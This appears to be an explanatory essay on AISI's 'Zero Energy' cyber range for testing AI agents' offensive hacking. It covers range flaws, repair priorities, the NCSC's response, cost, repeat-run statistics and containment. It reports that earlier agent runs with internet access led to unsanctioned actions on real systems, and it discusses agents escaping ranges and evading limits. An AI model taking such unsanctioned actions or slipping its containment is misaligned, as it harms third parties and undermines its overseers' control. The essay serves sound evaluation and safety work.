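| The router let agents pose as internal machines | Much easier | Stronger isolation, with separate outside and inside starts (planned) | Small, apart from extra runs |
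| Nobody responded to alerts | Easier | AI defenders or hired analysts | Cost, and results that vary more |
| Credential Guard was off | Easier, if agents steal stored logins | Run some Windows systems on physical machines | Slower to copy and reset |
| Updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier, if the route uses a flaw fixed since then | Install current updates before each round | Breaks comparison with old results |
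| No cloud identity services | Unclear | Build an imitation inside the range | A real service needs the internet |
| No real users | Easier in some ways, harder in others | Simulated staff | Consistent roles, files and timetables |
| No old clutter | Fewer dead ends, but fewer forgotten weaknesses | Add retired servers and dormant accounts | Hard to invent convincingly |
| A narrow goal | Harder than a simple theft | Also count theft of the research files | More complicated marking |

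Credential Guard, the Windows protection for stored logins, worked badly inside the range's virtual machines, so physical machines might solve the problem.

Faults that might let an agent act outside the test come first, regardless of their place on the list or their effect on realism. Faults that let an agent skip part of the network come next, because they can make other repairs pointless. For example, AISI could spend weeks strengthening the outward-facing machines, but that work would make no difference to an agent that can avoid them.

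After that, the order of the changes depends on the claim AISI wants to support. Its main claim is that the models can take over a hardened simulated network with no known attack path. Credential Guard and the old updates matter most for that claim, because they affect whether the network was really hardened. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took place between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI, so the updates were at least ten weeks old. Many companies are that far behind, but one that takes security as seriously as this one is supposed to would probably be more up to date. If AISI wanted to make a claim about typical companies, it would need to add responders, users and cloud services first, and might leave the updates as they are.

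Before repairing a fault in the range, testers can check the logs to see whether it mattered. If no agent stole stored logins on its way to the goal, turning on Credential Guard would probably change little. If every agent did, the range without Credential Guard was close to a different network from the one it was meant to simulate. An operator can read the logs in a few days, while moving Windows systems to physical machines could mean rebuilding part of the range.

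It is harder to decide what to do about the routes that the models found. AISI should repair the router fault, because it is a range artefact. But the models presumably also used weaknesses that a real company could have. If the builders close those after every test, the network will gradually become more secure than any company's, and a later model's failure will be weak evidence of how it would perform against a real company. If they leave them open, the range will remain about as hard as before. AISI could leave version 1's weaknesses in place and put new controls into a separate, harder range.

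A reviewer can help by recording each finding in a form that a builder can act on. For the router, the reviewer might write that agents can contact protected servers from the starting machine, which makes the attack easier. The reviewer might add that this invalidates claims about outside attackers but not comparisons between models, and that the fault is fixed when a disguised connection from that machine no longer gets an answer. A builder couldn't tell what to change or when to stop from a comment like "the network feels too open," even if it were a fair reaction to the same fault.

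### The NCSC's response

Peter Haigh responded for the NCSC on the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Help Net Security reports that he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own.

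Both points can be true because they concern different companies. The first is about every hardened organisation, including those with a good security team. The second is about an unknown share of all organisations. The range provides evidence that the models can beat strong controls, while the evidence that many companies have weaker controls comes from what the NCSC commonly sees when it works with them.

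A company can be weaker than Zero Energy in one respect and stronger in another. For example, a firm with careless administrators may pay another company to watch its alerts all night. Suppose 40% of companies have weaker controls than Zero Energy, and half of those have nobody who would respond in time. The range would then be a fair warning for 20% of companies and a doubtful one for another 20%. These figures are invented, but operators and incident responders could help estimate the real ones. The attacker would also have to get inside first, which the range didn't properly test.

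According to Diario TI, Haigh thought such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. Zero Energy provides no evidence either way, since nobody was there to react. His advice to companies includes continuous monitoring, a rehearsed plan for isolating machines, passkeys, protected administrator accounts, and installing updates within hours on systems exposed to the internet. The range had some of these protections, such as the dedicated administrator workstation, and was still compromised. This gives companies a reason not to rely on access controls alone, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the advice works.

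The caveat about disabled safeguards may soon matter less. Haigh also cited AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading ones by four to six months, and he expected some to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. People can often remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves, so once such models are available, the results with safeguards off would be a better guide to what criminals could do.

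### Expert time

AISI's range took five months to build, and two models solved it in their first test. Few people can build a convincing company network, as Ghanem complained, and the same people have to review it, repair it and read the logs. *AEGIS*, a paper on generating attack paths for cyber-defence exercises, reports that this kind of work takes up to 30 person-months of expert effort, or six people working full time for five months.

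Running the agents is cheap compared with paying several experts for months. At median cost, twelve runs come to about $2,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra and about $5,100 with GPT-6 Astra. If both models made twelve attempts from each of the two planned starting positions, the 48 runs would cost roughly $14,000. Runs from outside would probably take longer and cost more, but the total would still be comparatively small.

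It therefore makes sense to save experts' time by running agents on several variants of one network, which take less work to make than new networks. Repairing a router in Zero Energy, adding responders, or adding a second starting position would each create a new test, and the builders would have to make only the part that changed.

They can't leave all of that to programs, given AISI's doubts about generated ranges. If the models keep improving at the pace of 2026, a range that takes five months to build may be out of date by the time it opens. Builders could plan for this by designing the harder version before the first one is solved.

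### Repeating the test

A range is useful for comparing models only if each model faces the same network. AISI seems to have run some of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs at the same time, presumably on separate copies of the network. Half of the runs lasted at least about 15.4 hours and none took less than 5.3, so together they took at least 124 hours, more than the 96 hours in the four days from 10 to 13 November. SpecterOps advertises that it can run many ranges at once for AI evaluations, but copies that start out identical can still come to behave differently, as Prinos and Brush found when a security product reacted differently to the same attack two days later.

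Every repair also means that new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose AISI fixes the router and GPT-6.2 Astra then solves 8 of 12 runs, down from 12 of 12. If the repair made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. If the model solved 7 of 12, the figure would be about 4%. With a dozen runs on each version, AISI could therefore be reasonably sure of a large effect but would probably miss a small one.

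A change is easiest to interpret if the builders make it alone and run the same model before and after. If AISI repairs the router, adds defenders and installs new updates together, and the success rate falls to a third, it won't know which change was responsible. But making changes one at a time takes longer, and the builders may have only weeks with a new model. A compromise is to make the changes together and, if the result is surprising, undo them one at a time.

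The models change as well. TRT Haber reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI may no longer be able to run that version when the repaired range is ready, so a difference between the old and new results could come from either the network or the model. Keeping an unchanged copy of the old range solves this problem, because AISI can run the current version of the model on both. The copy also lets an outside reviewer check whether the faults were as serious as AISI thought.

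However, testers can't rely only on the original security updates. A network that was nearly up to date in August will look neglected by the following summer, and newer models may have learned about flaws that were unknown when AISI built it. Testers could keep one copy with the original updates for comparison and update another to support claims about present-day companies.

### Keeping the agents inside

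AISI ran all the Zero Energy tests without internet access, and CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI also monitored the models' actions to keep them within the limits of the test. AISI had good reason for these precautions, because runs it carried out with internet access in July 2026 led to unsanctioned actions on real systems.

A range like Zero Energy is harder to contain than one with a planted path, because its builders ask the agent to find a way through that they don't know about. An agent that can do this may also find an unknown way out of the simulated company, and the router fault shows that a review can miss such an opening. That fault only made the attack easier, but the same mistake at the edge of a range with an internet connection could expose other people's computers. Cutting the connection is therefore much safer than telling the agent what is out of bounds.

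Isolation also makes the network somewhat less realistic. A real intruder can look up documentation, download tools and ask other people for help. An agent on Zero Energy had to work with what it already knew and whatever was on its machine, which may be one reason it built so many tools. The companies AISI has in mind also use internet services, especially cloud services that manage employees' logins. AISI can't connect the range to a real cloud login service without opening the range to the internet.

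Builders can imitate part of the internet inside the range, as NIST's description of cyber ranges allows. AISI plans a starting position outside the company, which will need something like this. A few simulated websites and a copy of common documentation might be enough. A convincing imitation of a large cloud identity service would take much more work, and any simplification in it could become a new range artefact that an agent exploits or gets stuck on.

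If a test needs a live service, the testers could allow a single connection to that service, block everything else, and have someone who can stop the run watch it. But then someone would have to watch runs that last 15 hours or more, and the provider would have to agree to an AI agent attacking its customers' login system, even if the only customer were fictional. For now, leaving out the cloud is probably the better choice, provided that AISI keeps stating next to the results that the cloud was left out.
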